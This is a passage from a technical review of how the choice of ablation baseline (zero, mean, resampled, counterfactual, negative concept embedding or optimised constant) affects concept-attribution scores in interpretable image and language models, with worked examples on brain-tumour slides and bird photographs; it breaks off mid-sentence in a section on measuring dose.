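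Rountree and colleagues prove that setting a concept to zero isn't the same as deleting it. The head computes a relevance value for each concept, raises *e* to that power, and divides by the total over all concepts. A zero vector has a relevance of 0, and since *e* to the power 0 is 1, it still adds 1 to the total. Suppose three concepts have relevance values of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting the first concept to zero lowers its relevance to 0, and the second concept's weight rises to 58%. The measured change in the output then includes both the loss of the first concept and a more than doubled contribution from the second. The effect is smaller when there are many concepts. If 7 concepts out of 112 had a relevance of 2 and the rest had 0, zeroing one of the 7 would raise the other weights by only about 4%.

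Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes such as "has yellow belly". A test image has about 7 of these attributes on average. They compared CCW-Net with a concept bottleneck model, which represents each concept by a single probability and predicts the species from those probabilities. For each photograph, they set one concept at a time to absent, using the zero vector in CCW-Net and a probability of 0 in the bottleneck model, and recorded how much the output changed. They then divided each concept's change by the sum of the changes for all 112. Concepts labelled present accounted for 91.3% of the total in CCW-Net but only 41.6% in the bottleneck model, where more than half of the effect came from concepts labelled absent.

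Setting an absent concept to zero can change the output because the model rarely predicts exactly zero for it. A probability of 0.09 for "has yellow belly" counts as a correct prediction of absence, yet the head still multiplies it by the concept's weights. Absent concepts also outnumber present ones by about 105 to 7. If all concepts had equally large weights and the present ones had probabilities of 1, an average probability of about 0.09 among the absent ones would give them 58% of the total measured effect. The bottleneck model can therefore predict 97.7% of the attributes correctly and still have most of its measured effect come from absent concepts. Outright errors, which affect two or three of the 112 attributes per photograph, add to this.

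Rountree and colleagues attribute the gap to the architecture, because they trained neither bird model with the extra losses they propose for aligning concepts with outputs. But the two models also differ in the weight on the loss for predicting concepts correctly, which is 1 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the bottleneck model. A lower weight means a smaller penalty for leaving an absent concept's probability above 0, so some of the gap may come from this setting. The underlying image network had also trained on about 80% of the test photographs, and the results might be worse on new ones.

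A task in which a model controls an aircraft gives better evidence for the architecture. Rountree and colleagues swapped in concept vectors from similar real inputs instead of the zero vector. Without the extra losses, 88.1% of the effect ran through the concepts that were present, compared with 50.0% in an earlier model that represents each concept by one number. But a clean zero doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right concepts. When they added a "placebo" concept to the aircraft model, it carried 98.2% of the effect without the extra losses and still carried 28.2% with them.

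### Choosing the reference set

The comparison a mean baseline provides depends on which inputs are averaged. *Circuit Breaking* averages over all the training data. Li and Janson do the same for ordinary mean ablation, but they also test an otherwise almost identical method that averages over counterfactual inputs, which are altered so that the original answer no longer applies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also averages over altered inputs when it checks its results with a mean baseline.

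*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the general rule that a mean baseline removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. In language models, this can isolate a task. If every sentence in the reference set has the form "John gave a drink to Mary" with different names, the average keeps whatever the component encodes about the form and removes only what it encodes about the names. If the reference set were random web text, the average would lose the form too.

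The same rule applies to tumour slides. Suppose the average necrosis activation is 0.9 on high-grade slides and 0.1 on all others, and one high-grade slide has an activation of 0.8. The table uses the mean-baseline formula above, with α = 0.5 and the other values from the worked example.

| Reference set | Average activation | Score for necrosis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other tumours | 0.10 | 0.61 |
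| All slides, of which 20% are high-grade | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| All slides, of which 80% are high-grade | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Only high-grade slides | 0.90 | −0.09 |

The slide and the model are the same in every row, and a zero baseline would give the same score in all four. The first row is the closest to a counterfactual comparison, because it measures necrosis against tumours that mostly lack it. The last row compares the slide with others of its own class. This helps show what is unusual about this high-grade tumour, but it hides the evidence that makes high-grade tumours recognisable, because anything typical of the class scores close to zero.

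The two middle rows differ only in the mix of classes. With the same model and the same slide, a hospital that treats mostly severe cases would get a necrosis score of 0.05, while another hospital would get 0.47. Wang and colleagues use a class-weighted training loss, a common way to stop large classes from dominating. An average over the training slides has no such correction unless the researcher adds one, for example by averaging within each class and then across the classes. With two classes, that would put the average at 0.5 and the score at 0.26, whatever the mix.

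Sometimes there is no good reference set for a mean baseline. Park and colleagues wanted to ablate heads in models that solve open-ended maths problems, where the texts differ in length, subject and stage of reasoning, so an average over them may not represent any stage well. They tried a mean baseline on two groups of five heads in one model, one that had emerged during training for reasoning and one from the original model. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the mean baseline discriminated poorly, and used zero instead. However, the mean baseline was accurate if the two groups were equally important, and a single pilot can't rule that out.

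### Averages that no input produces

*Circuit Breaking* gives the main argument for the mean baseline, that the mean is the best general estimate of a value when the true value isn't available to a later component. This works well for a value that varies smoothly around its mean, but badly for a concept that is either present or absent, because the mean then lies between the only two values that occur.

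Suppose a biomarker has the value $c = 1$ when it is present and $c = 0$ when it is absent, and a nonlinear head computes the logit $8(c - 0.5)^2$. The logit is 2 in both cases, so the biomarker's presence has no effect on it. If half the slides in the reference set have the biomarker, the average value is 0.5 and the logit at that average is 0. The mean-baseline score is then 2 for every slide, so the biomarker looks like strong evidence for the class whether or not the patient has it. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of the slides have the biomarker, every slide's score is $8q(1-q)$, which is still 0.72 when $q$ is 10%.

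A zero baseline gives the correct score of 0 here, but only because 0 is one of the two real values. The example also depends on the curved head. With a linear head, the logit at the average value equals the average of the logits, so the mean-baseline scores would be positive on some slides and negative on others, or zero on all of them.

In ConceptM³oE, the risk is probably greater for biomarkers than for morphology. Wang and colleagues give the morphology concepts graded labels between 0 and 1, so an intermediate activation for pleomorphism can represent a moderate degree of it, which occurs in real slides. The biomarker labels are only 0 or 1. A slide may still get an intermediate activation for H3K27M if the model's prediction is uncertain, but no training label represents a tumour halfway between having the marker and lacking it. In CCW-Net, training deliberately pushes the vectors'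 lengths away from the middle of the range, so for an attribute that half the birds have, a mean baseline could fall where there are hardly any real vectors.

### Concepts that are directions

An image classifier may represent a concept such as "striped" as a direction in the space of a layer's values, since most classifiers have no separate component for each concept. A higher value along that direction then means more stripes. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) finds such directions in ordinary convolutional classifiers. It averages the layer's feature maps over a set of example images of the concept and over a set of random images, then subtracts one average from the other. Averaging over image positions as well leaves one number for each feature map, and these numbers form the direction $d$.

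At each position in an image, the feature maps give a vector $f$. Its coefficient along the direction is

$$k = \frac{f\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

Zeroing a direction means subtracting $k\,d$ from $f$, which sets the coefficient to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $d$ unchanged. This is not the same as removing the concept. A coefficient of zero doesn't mean "no stripes", since images without stripes can have coefficients well above zero.

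Suppose two feature maps have values $f = (3, 1)$ at some position and the concept direction is $d = (1, 1)$. The coefficient is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and subtracting 2 × (1, 1) sets it to zero, leaving (1, −1). If the layer ends with a ReLU, it can never produce the −1, so the result is off-distribution. Applying ReLU again gives (1, 0), which the layer could produce, but the coefficient is then 0.5.

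De Santis and colleagues avoid most of this problem when they test their method by removing concepts. They compute the average coefficient over random images and subtract only the part of $k$ above that average. If random images average 1.5 in the example, they would subtract 0.5 × (1, 1), leaving (2.5, 0.5). They leave a position unchanged if its coefficient is already below the average. Along this direction, they are therefore using a mean baseline with random images as the reference set, except that it can only lower the coefficient. The subtraction also unintentionally affects any other concept whose direction isn't at right angles to $d$. For example, the coefficient of a concept with the direction (1, 0) would fall from 3 to 2.5.

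They removed each concept in ten steps and recorded the class logit at every step. In ResNet50V2, a standard image classifier, the logit averaged 4.23 above its level after full removal for the concepts that Visual-TCAV had ranked first for their class, 0.49 for those ranked second, and 0.02 for those ranked third. The ranking therefore agreed with the removal test in this network, although each class had only a few concepts to rank.

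The Visual-TCAV attribution itself uses a different baseline, with every feature map in the layer set to zero. It averages the gradient of the class logit along a straight path from this baseline to the actual values (integrated gradients), then gives more weight to the feature maps and image regions that match the concept. De Santis and colleagues tested the choice of zero by substituting the average feature maps of random images. The attributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average, and the rank correlation between the old and new values was at least 0.98 in all three networks tested.

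The correlation is less reassuring than it looks because it compares the order of images for one concept. In the linear case, a new baseline can't change that order as long as α is constant. Visual-TCAV isn't linear, so the result shows some stability, but a new baseline can more easily change the order of concepts within an image. The check included only one concept for each class, such as "striped" for zebras and "brass" for French horns, so it couldn't have detected two concepts changing places.

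## Is the representation of an absent concept a neutral baseline?

A classifier's head may never have received a zero vector or an average during training. It is more likely to have received the negative concept embedding, because concept embedding models use that embedding whenever a concept is absent. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced these models as an alternative to the concept bottleneck model, whose head receives only one number per concept.

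### How a model learns to represent absence

A concept embedding model computes $c^+$ and $c^-$ from the image and passes their mixture, weighted by the activation $p$, to the head. Training jointly reduces the errors in the predicted class and in the activations. $c^-$ gets its meaning from the mixture because no label specifies what it should contain. If a photograph shows a bird without white wings and $p$ is close to 0, the head receives almost pure $c^-$, so training shapes $c^-$ to help classify birds without white wings.

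The design also lets an expert correct the model. If $p$ is 0.1 for a concept that the expert can see in the image, the expert sets $p$ to 1, and the head receives $c^+$ instead of a mixture that is 90% $c^-$. To prepare the head for such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replace each concept's activation with its true label, 0 or 1, with 25% probability during training. The head is therefore regularly trained on unmixed embeddings, which is the main reason to expect it to work with $c^-$ as a baseline.

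The random corrections don't quite match the ablation, though, because they use true labels and so give the head a pure $c^-$ only for images in which the concept is absent. An ablation is most useful when the concept is present, and it then inserts a $c^-$ computed from an image that shows the concept. Training does little to shape that vector, because the gradient of the class error is multiplied by $1-p$ on its way from the mixture to $c^-$. With $p$ at 0.98, only 2% of the gradient gets through, and when a random correction sets $p$ to 1, none does.

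Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a similar case by deliberately setting concepts to the wrong value in models that classify birds and faces. The models lost little accuracy when a few values were wrong, but more as the number grew. Ablating one concept is therefore unlikely to put the head in a state it can't handle. But the suggested reason the models tolerate a few wrong values is that the "incorrect" embedding may still carry information about the class, in which case it isn't neutral.

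ConceptM³oE uses the same pairs of embeddings, but Wang and colleagues don't include random corrections in the training objective. The head still receives nearly pure negative embeddings whenever an activation is close to 0, but always with the slide's residual added.

### What the score measures

With a linear head, no residual and the slide's own $c^-$ as the baseline, the score is $\alpha\,p\,w\cdot(c^+ - c^-)$, the first term of the formula in the second section. If the concept is absent, $p$ is close to 0 and so is the score, even if the concept's presence would change the head's output a lot. The score is also close to 0 with a nonlinear head, because the ablation replaces $c^-$ with itself. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the head's output doesn't depend on the concept or that the concept is absent.

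If the vector includes a residual, an absent concept's score comes almost entirely from the residual, so even a large score would not reflect the concept's absence. Like $c^-$, CCW-Net's zero vector can't be used as a baseline to measure the effect of absence, because zero represents absence in that model.

### A diagnosis that rests on missing markers

Pathologists recognise some tumours partly by the absence of certain markers. Wang and colleagues describe a non-glial tumour that their model classified correctly, with activations of 0.032 for GFAP and 0.068 for synaptophysin. An independent neuropathologist called the absence of these two markers the most important evidence. When both are negative, the tumour is either a high-grade tumour of the central nervous system or a non-glial one.

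Suppose that the head is linear, there is no residual, and the pathway's weight is 0.3. Suppose also that the non-glial logit is 5 lower with GFAP present than with GFAP absent, so $w\cdot(c^+ - c^-)$ is −5. The scores for GFAP would then be

| Baseline | Calculation | Score for non-glial |
|---|---|---|
| Negative embedding | 0.3 × 0.032 × (−5) | −0.05 |
| Mean, with an average activation of 0.7 | 0.3 × (0.032 − 0.7) × (−5) | 1.00 |
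| Positive embedding | 0.3 × (1 − 0.032) × 5 | 1.45 |

With the negative embedding, one of the two most important markers gets a slightly negative score. This is arithmetically correct because the small remaining activation counts against a non-glial tumour. But the pathologist is comparing the slide with one that has GFAP, and only the positive embedding allows that comparison directly. A researcher who wants to credit absence has to switch each concept to its opposite state, using $c^+$ for absent concepts and $c^-$ for present ones, and report which switch produced each score.

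The choice of baseline would matter for the paper's own findings. In the gradient × input charts, GFAP has an attribution of 2.82 for non-glial tumours in the synergy pathway, which Wang and colleagues interpret as evidence from GFAP's absence. Gradient × input can assign an attribution to an absent marker because its implicit baseline is zero and $c^-$ itself can add to the logit. With $c^-$ as the baseline, the logit-ablation score for the same marker would be almost zero, apart from whatever the residual contributed.

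A robot experiment also provides evidence that a model can make good use of a negative embedding. Mao and colleagues trained a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The object the arm has to handle often leaves the camera's view, and the negative embedding represents this situation, in which the arm has to search. When they trained the controller without the embedding, the average success rate over five simulated tasks fell from 88% to 77%. The rate fell on every task, although the standard errors were as large as 24 points.

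### Absent and unknown

A negative GFAP test is different from having no GFAP test. Wang and colleagues account for this difference in their training labels. If a laboratory didn't run a stain, or a report doesn't mention a finding, they leave that concept out of the concept error for that slide. But the model has no third embedding for "unknown". The negative embedding represents a negative result, so using it as a baseline replaces one finding with another.

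Suppose a slide is GFAP-positive, and the low-grade logit gets 1 point from a positive result, 0 from an unknown result, and −2 from a negative result. Switching to $c^-$ lowers the logit by 3 points, 1 from removing the positive result and 2 from adding a negative result that no laboratory reported. A pathologist who wants to know how much the test helped needs the 1-point drop, while the 3-point drop shows how the diagnosis would change with the opposite result.

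With a linear head, the nearest substitute for "unknown" is a mixture with $p$ set to the concept's frequency among comparable patients. This is close to a mean baseline and likewise depends on the reference set.

For the graded morphology concepts, $c^-$ represents the low end of a scale. Low cellularity is a classic feature of low-grade tumours, according to the neuropathologist who reviewed the model's cases. If the model has learned this, replacing high cellularity with $c^-$ both removes evidence for a high-grade tumour and adds evidence for a low-grade one.

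### Three versions of the negative embedding

Each slide has a different $c^-$, so using it as the replacement fails Li and Janson's condition that a replacement should carry no information about the current input. A researcher could instead use the average of $c^-$ over many slides, or build a model that learns one constant negative embedding per concept.

Switching from the slide's own $c^-$ to an average $\bar c^-$ adds one term to the score:

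$$\alpha\,w\cdot(c^- - \bar c^-)$$

In the worked example from the second section, the slide's own $c^-$ contributes −0.25 to the logit, and the score is 0.70. If the average negative embedding contributes −0.75, the score rises to 0.95. For a slide with the same embeddings on which the concept is completely absent, the score is 0 with its own $c^-$ and 0.25 with the average. That 0.25 reflects the difference between two representations of the same absent concept, this slide's $c^-$ and the average one, rather than credit for the concept's absence.

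| Replacement | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The slide's own $c^-$ | Anything that $c^-$ encodes about this slide | The concept's presence and the residual |
| Average $c^-$ | What is typical of $c^-$ over the averaged slides | The concept's presence and everything specific to this slide |
| Learned constant | What training stored in the constant | The same, but with a replacement that the head can learn to use |

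The average also depends on which slides go into it. The model computes a $c^-$ for every slide, including those that clearly show the concept, where $c^-$ has had little training. An average over slides without the concept is closer to what the head has received.

### How a negative embedding can reveal the class

The slide-specific part of $c^-$ matters because it can contain information about the diagnosis. The concept error only requires the two embeddings together to produce the right activation, so training can otherwise use their numbers for anything that improves the classification. Such extra information is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found signs of it in the embedding for "has white wings". Birds with and without white wings formed two clusters, and within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together.

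Suppose both embeddings of a concept contain the same leaked vector $l(x)$, so that $c^+ = a^+ + l(x)$ and $c^- = a^- + l(x)$, where $a^+$ and $a^-$ are fixed. The mixture then contains $l(x)$ at any activation. With the slide's own $c^-$ as the baseline, the leaked part cancels and the score is $\alpha\,p\,w\cdot(a^+ - a^-)$. An average baseline leaves $\alpha\,w\cdot(l(x) - \bar l)$ in the score, where $\bar l$ is the average leak, so the score includes information unrelated to the concept. The slide's own $c^-$ therefore isolates the concept better, even though it fails Li and Janson's condition, provided that both embeddings leak the same information.

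Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give evidence that they sometimes don't. The study first defines leakage for models that represent each concept by one number. Its main measure is

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The model's representation of the concept is $\hat c$, and the true label is $c$. If true necrosis labels removed 20% of the uncertainty about a diagnosis and the model's necrosis activations removed 35%, the leakage score would be 0.15. A second measure makes the same comparison for information about other concepts.

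Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. On one synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted about 99% of concepts and 99% of classes correctly. They then gave each model's head the true concept values. One model did as well as a head trained on true values, while the other did 30 points worse because its head had relied on extra information in the activations. Across eight dataset settings, the CTL score's correlation with this drop in performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always higher than an older leakage measure's. The correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions, the only medical images in the study.

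The same formula doesn't work for concept embeddings, because the number of dimensions biases estimates of mutual information, and a vector can't be compared fairly with a yes-or-no label. Parisini and colleagues therefore compared concept embedding models with one another. Models whose vectors carried more information about the class were more accurate, while concept accuracy made no clear difference. Stronger training on the concept labels made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the others. In models with one number per concept, stronger concept training generally reduced leakage.

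They also compared the embedding that matches a concept's true state with the one that doesn't. On two of the five datasets, one synthetic and one of bird photographs, the matching embedding was more informative about the class. They call this alignment leakage, and it was stronger in models trained with more random corrections. When this leakage occurs, switching a present concept to $c^-$ replaces a more informative vector with a less informative one, so the correct class's logit could fall even if the concept was irrelevant to the class. The random corrections that train the head to handle $c^-$ may therefore also inflate the score.

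Nobody has measured how much information ConceptM³oE leaks. Wang and colleagues estimate that its concept vectors carry 12.3 to 14.2 nats of information about the class (a nat is about 1.44 bits), slightly more than the vectors of a model without concepts. But information about a label with four possible values can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, so the estimates can't be correct as amounts. They also don't separate leaked information from what the concept labels would provide anyway.

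### Models with a constant negative embedding

Two newer designs learn constant embeddings. Their purpose is to make an expert's corrections work on unusual inputs, but they also provide natural baselines.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added black and white specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. Even with every concept set to its true value, an ordinary concept embedding model was much less accurate on the noisy images than on clean ones. A plain bottleneck model didn't have this problem, because a corrected concept is just a 0 or a 1. In a concept embedding model, the corrected vector still comes from the noisy image. A baseline made from the slide's own $c^-$ has the same weakness, so a badly stained slide could have an abnormal "neutral" state.

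Their model, MixCEM, learns a constant positive and a constant negative embedding for each concept and adds an image-specific residual to each. It multiplies the residual by $1 - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty of the activation in bits. At $p = 0.99$ the residual keeps 92% of its strength, at 0.8 it keeps 28%, and at 0.5 it disappears. During training, the model randomly drops residuals and must also classify images from the constant embeddings alone. If $\bar c^+$ and $\bar c^-$ are the constants and $s(x)$ is whatever remains of the residuals after scaling and mixing, a logit-ablation score with $\bar c^-$ as the baseline would be

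$$\alpha\left[\,p\;w\cdot(\bar c^+ - \bar c^-) + w\cdot s(x)\right]$$

For a single set of predictions, α is 1. Only $p$ changes between images in the first term, so that term has the same meaning for every image. The second term contains all the image-specific information. A researcher could report the two terms separately. The head has also learned to use $\bar c^-$, which is the same vector whether or not the image shows the concept.

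In the noise tests, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than an ordinary concept embedding model's. The gain was largest on animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts. MixCEM also did better on blurred and distorted images. When the concept list was incomplete, it didn't always regain the accuracy it had on clean images, and on one dataset with automatically generated concept labels it was less accurate than a classifier that used only the corrected concepts.

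*V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer constraint. Each concept has two learned constants, and training pulls its image-specific embeddings towards $\mu^+$ when the concept is present and $\mu^-$ when it is absent. When an expert corrects a concept, the constant for the corrected state replaces the whole embedding, so nothing from the image remains in it. Correcting a concept to absent is therefore the same operation as ablating it with $\mu^-$ as the baseline.

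De Santis and colleagues measured how tightly the embeddings for each state cluster together, to check how well the constants represent real embeddings. On five datasets of images and texts, ordinary concept embedding models scored 0.32 to 0.65 and V-CEM scored 0.41 to 0.98, where 1 is the tightest possible. V-CEM's 0.41 was for photographs of faces, where the embeddings still varied a lot, so replacing one with $\mu^-$ would remove much more than the named concept. V-CEM was about as accurate as an ordinary concept embedding model on normal inputs and responded much better to corrections on noisy ones, though random noise was the only kind of unusual input tested. A stronger pull towards the constants made corrections more effective but lowered accuracy.

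Neither paper computes logit-ablation scores. Both designs also require training a new model, so their constants can't explain the predictions of a classifier already in use.

### The case for allowing leakage

Leakage helps when the listed concepts don't include everything needed for the classification. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by training models on bird and animal photographs with either all the labelled concepts or a random selection of them. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

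| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, 25% of concepts | Animals, all concepts | Animals, 10% of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 71.0 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 76.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| MixCEM | 76.5 | 74.5 | 89.9 | 88.7 |

The plain bottleneck lost 11 to 15 points with the shorter lists, while the two models that allow leakage lost only 1 to 2. The difference is larger for brain tumours. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the two-level model averaged an F1 score of 74.7%, which fell to 36.8% when each concept could pass on only its activation. Their ten concepts are not a complete list. For a correctly classified ependymoma, the neuropathologist found the model's six leading concepts reasonable but not enough to justify the diagnosis, which experts base largely on the tumour's form and growth pattern.

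Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. They argue that if a model classifies birds equally well after losing up to 90% of its concepts, its accuracy must depend heavily on information outside those concepts, which may make such models unsuitable for high-risk decisions. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its representation of grade.

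Both sides can be right because they want different things from the model. A hospital that needs an accurate diagnosis has good reason to allow leakage, but leakage makes a score for "tumour grade" harder to trust. Using the patient's own $c^-$ as the baseline would remove the signs of spread from that score only to the extent that both embeddings encode them the same way.

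## Can the baseline be chosen on principle?

A zero vector and a mean are easy to compute, and a concept embedding model already provides negative embeddings, but this doesn't show that any of them is the right baseline. Several researchers instead start from a principle, such as using only values that real inputs produce, or damaging the network as little as possible. Each principle leads to a definite baseline, but the baselines differ because each principle suits a different question about the model.

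### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a second, randomly chosen input. The component does produce this value on some input, whereas it may never produce its average. For the earlier biomarker, which is always 0 or 1, the mean baseline of 0.5 gave a misleading score of 2. Resampling puts in 0 or 1, which leaves the output unchanged and gives the correct score of 0.

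A single draw is unreliable. In the zebra network, replacing a stripes value of 0.9 with the 0 from a photograph of a horse lowers the zebra logit by 2.7, but replacing it with the 0.95 from a photograph of another zebra raises the logit by 0.15. Averaging over many draws fixes this. With a linear head, that average approaches the mean-baseline score, so resampling adds little except a measure of the spread. With a nonlinear head the two can differ, because resampling averages the logits while a mean baseline gives the logit of an average value. In ConceptM³oE, only a pathway's small head would have to run again for each draw, so extra draws would take little compute.

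Even a real value can mislead the rest of the network. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels that relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best it could do is give each label a probability of 50%. If a researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier receives false information and gives 100% to the wrong label. This affects a logit-ablation score less than a measure of error, because opposite changes in a logit cancel when the researcher averages over draws, while errors do not.

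A replacement value can also be abnormal in combination with the values around it. A necrosis vector from a low-grade slide may be normal on that slide, but not beside nine other concept vectors from a high-grade slide. It also contains the low-grade slide's residual and any leaked information about that slide's diagnosis. Li and Janson point out that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that no input produces. They therefore judge a replacement by whether the later computation uses the new value as evidence for something, not by whether the combination is normal.

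### A matched counterfactual

Counterfactual ablation reduces the clash by using a second input chosen to match the first in everything except the information under study. One test for language models uses sentences such as "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18", where the model should continue with a number above 89. The counterfactual changes only 1889 to 1801, which makes almost any continuation acceptable. The researcher then runs the model on the first sentence, replacing the component's value with its value from the second.

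Someone has to write such a partner prompt for each task, and its words have to line up with the original's. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so a component working on "city" receives a value computed for a different word. They expect the same difficulty with misspelled words, reordered sentences, and most behaviour outside purpose-built tests. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of language models, uses counterfactual replacements throughout but treats them as a convention, and doesn't claim that its results hold when activity is replaced with zero.

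A tumour slide with necrosis has no counterfactual partner, meaning a second slide of the same tumour without the necrosis. The nearest substitute in a concept embedding model is the slide's own negative embedding, $c^-$. Both $c^-$ and a counterfactual replacement depend on the current input, so both fail Li and Janson's no-information condition. This is not a decisive objection to using $c^-$, since Li and Janson think that counterfactual ablation, where a good partner exists, may be the best of the earlier methods at isolating lost information. The larger difference is that the altered sentence used in counterfactual ablation is a real input, while the $c^-$ of a slide with obvious necrosis is a vector that training has hardly shaped.

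### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson base their own method, optimal ablation, on how well the model could have performed without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never encountered in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the replacement that minimizes spoofing.

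They measure damage by a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which compares the ablated model's output with the intact model's. The optimal constant is the value with the smallest average loss over a set of inputs:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_A(x,a),\, \mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the component. By definition, $a^*$ minimizes $g$, and $g(a^*)$ is the optimal gap. Li and Janson prove that no replacement independent of the input can have a smaller gap. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their gaps are values of $g$ and can't be below its minimum. Resampling draws a random replacement that doesn't depend on the current input, so its gap is an average of values of $g$, which can't be below the minimum either.

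There is no formula for $a^*$ in a general network. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it step by step with gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated each of 156 components separately (144 attention heads and the 12 blocks of neurons between them). The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

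| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the zero-ablation gap and two thirds of the mean-ablation gap are avoidable damage, which Li and Janson attribute to spoofing. The proof already guarantees that the optimal gap is smaller than these, so the table's gap figures only show how much smaller. The last column is better evidence that the method measures something useful, because the optimal constant isn't guaranteed to rank components as counterfactual ablation does, though this comparison still treats counterfactual ablation as the standard.

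Optimal and counterfactual ablation give nearly the same result for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the optimal one. A minority of components must account for most of that difference. Either spoofing inflates their counterfactual gaps, or the optimal constant lets the network work without them in a way it normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge the second possibility for circuits, where an optimised constant may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

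*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proposes learning replacement values for image and tabular inputs instead of fixing them in advance. In a test built from handwritten digits, the structure of an artificial decision tree gave the true importance of every input, and the learned values led to more accurate attributions than the alternatives. This result supports learning a baseline in general, but not Li and Janson's particular loss or its use on internal components.

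Training the network with random components switched off can also reduce spoofing, because later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". Zero ablation would then measure deletion accurately. Li and Janson object that this changes the model under study and encourages the network to duplicate the same computation across many components, which would make each component look less important. The objection also applies in part to the concept models with learned constants, whose heads are trained on those constants.

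### Does the optimal constant suit a single score?

With a linear head, optimal ablation can lead straight back to the mean. Let $u = w\cdot v$ be what a concept contributes to a class logit on one slide, and let $t = w\cdot b$ be what the baseline contributes. The average squared change in the logit is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(u-t)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(u) + (\bar u - t)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the baseline, and the second disappears when $t$ equals the average contribution $\bar u$. The mean vector satisfies this condition for every class at once. With a linear head, the mean is therefore a principled choice of baseline under squared error, because it minimizes that error.

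Li and Janson's version of this result assumes that whatever multiplies the component is unrelated to its value. Pathway weights may break that assumption. Suppose half the slides have a pathway weight of 0.6 and a concept contribution of 2, while the other half have a weight of 0.2 and a contribution of 0. The average contribution is 1. But an error on the first half counts nine times as much in the final logit's squared error, because the pathway weights are squared too (0.36 versus 0.04). The constant contribution that minimizes the squared error is therefore (0.36 × 2 + 0.04 × 0) / (0.36 + 0.04) = 1.8, close to the value on the heavily weighted slides.

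With a nonlinear head, the optimal constant can be much better than the mean. For the biomarker whose head gives 2 at both 0 and 1, replacing the input with either value leaves every output unchanged, so both are optimal and the score is 0. Using the optimal constant avoids the empty middle of the range, even if nobody has checked how the values are distributed.

$a^*$ is still not an exact match for a logit-ablation score. The score concerns one class on one slide, while $a^*$ minimises an average over many slides and, in Li and Janson's experiments, over the whole set of output probabilities. Those probabilities don't change if a constant adds 5 to every class's logit. Two constants can therefore both be optimal, with the same gap, and give scores for one class that differ by 5 before the pathway weight is applied. Starting the search at the mean makes a large arbitrary shift less likely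 but doesn't rule one out. A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by minimising the change in the class's own logit. With a linear head and a constant pathway weight, however, this brings back the mean baseline and its negative scores for slides slightly below average.

Some components have no harmless constant. Li and Janson note that if a component normally gives strong, exact information, every value it could take may point to a particular input, with no value that represents uncertainty between inputs. A head trained on clear positives and clear negatives could be in this position. Optimal ablation then gives the least harmful constant, but the gap still includes some spoofing. The method is best suited to ranking components over a dataset. For one patient's slide, it would mainly be useful for checking the mean baseline, since a large difference between their losses would show that the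 mean causes avoidable damage.

### Measuring the dose

Instead of looking for one correct replacement, a researcher can measure how much of a known difference each replacement removes. Ahmad and colleagues do this for matched true and false statements, using the scale introduced in the first section. If a neuron has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the midpoint is $m = \tfrac12(a(x)+a(x'))$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x')-a(x)$. A replacement value $v$ has the dose

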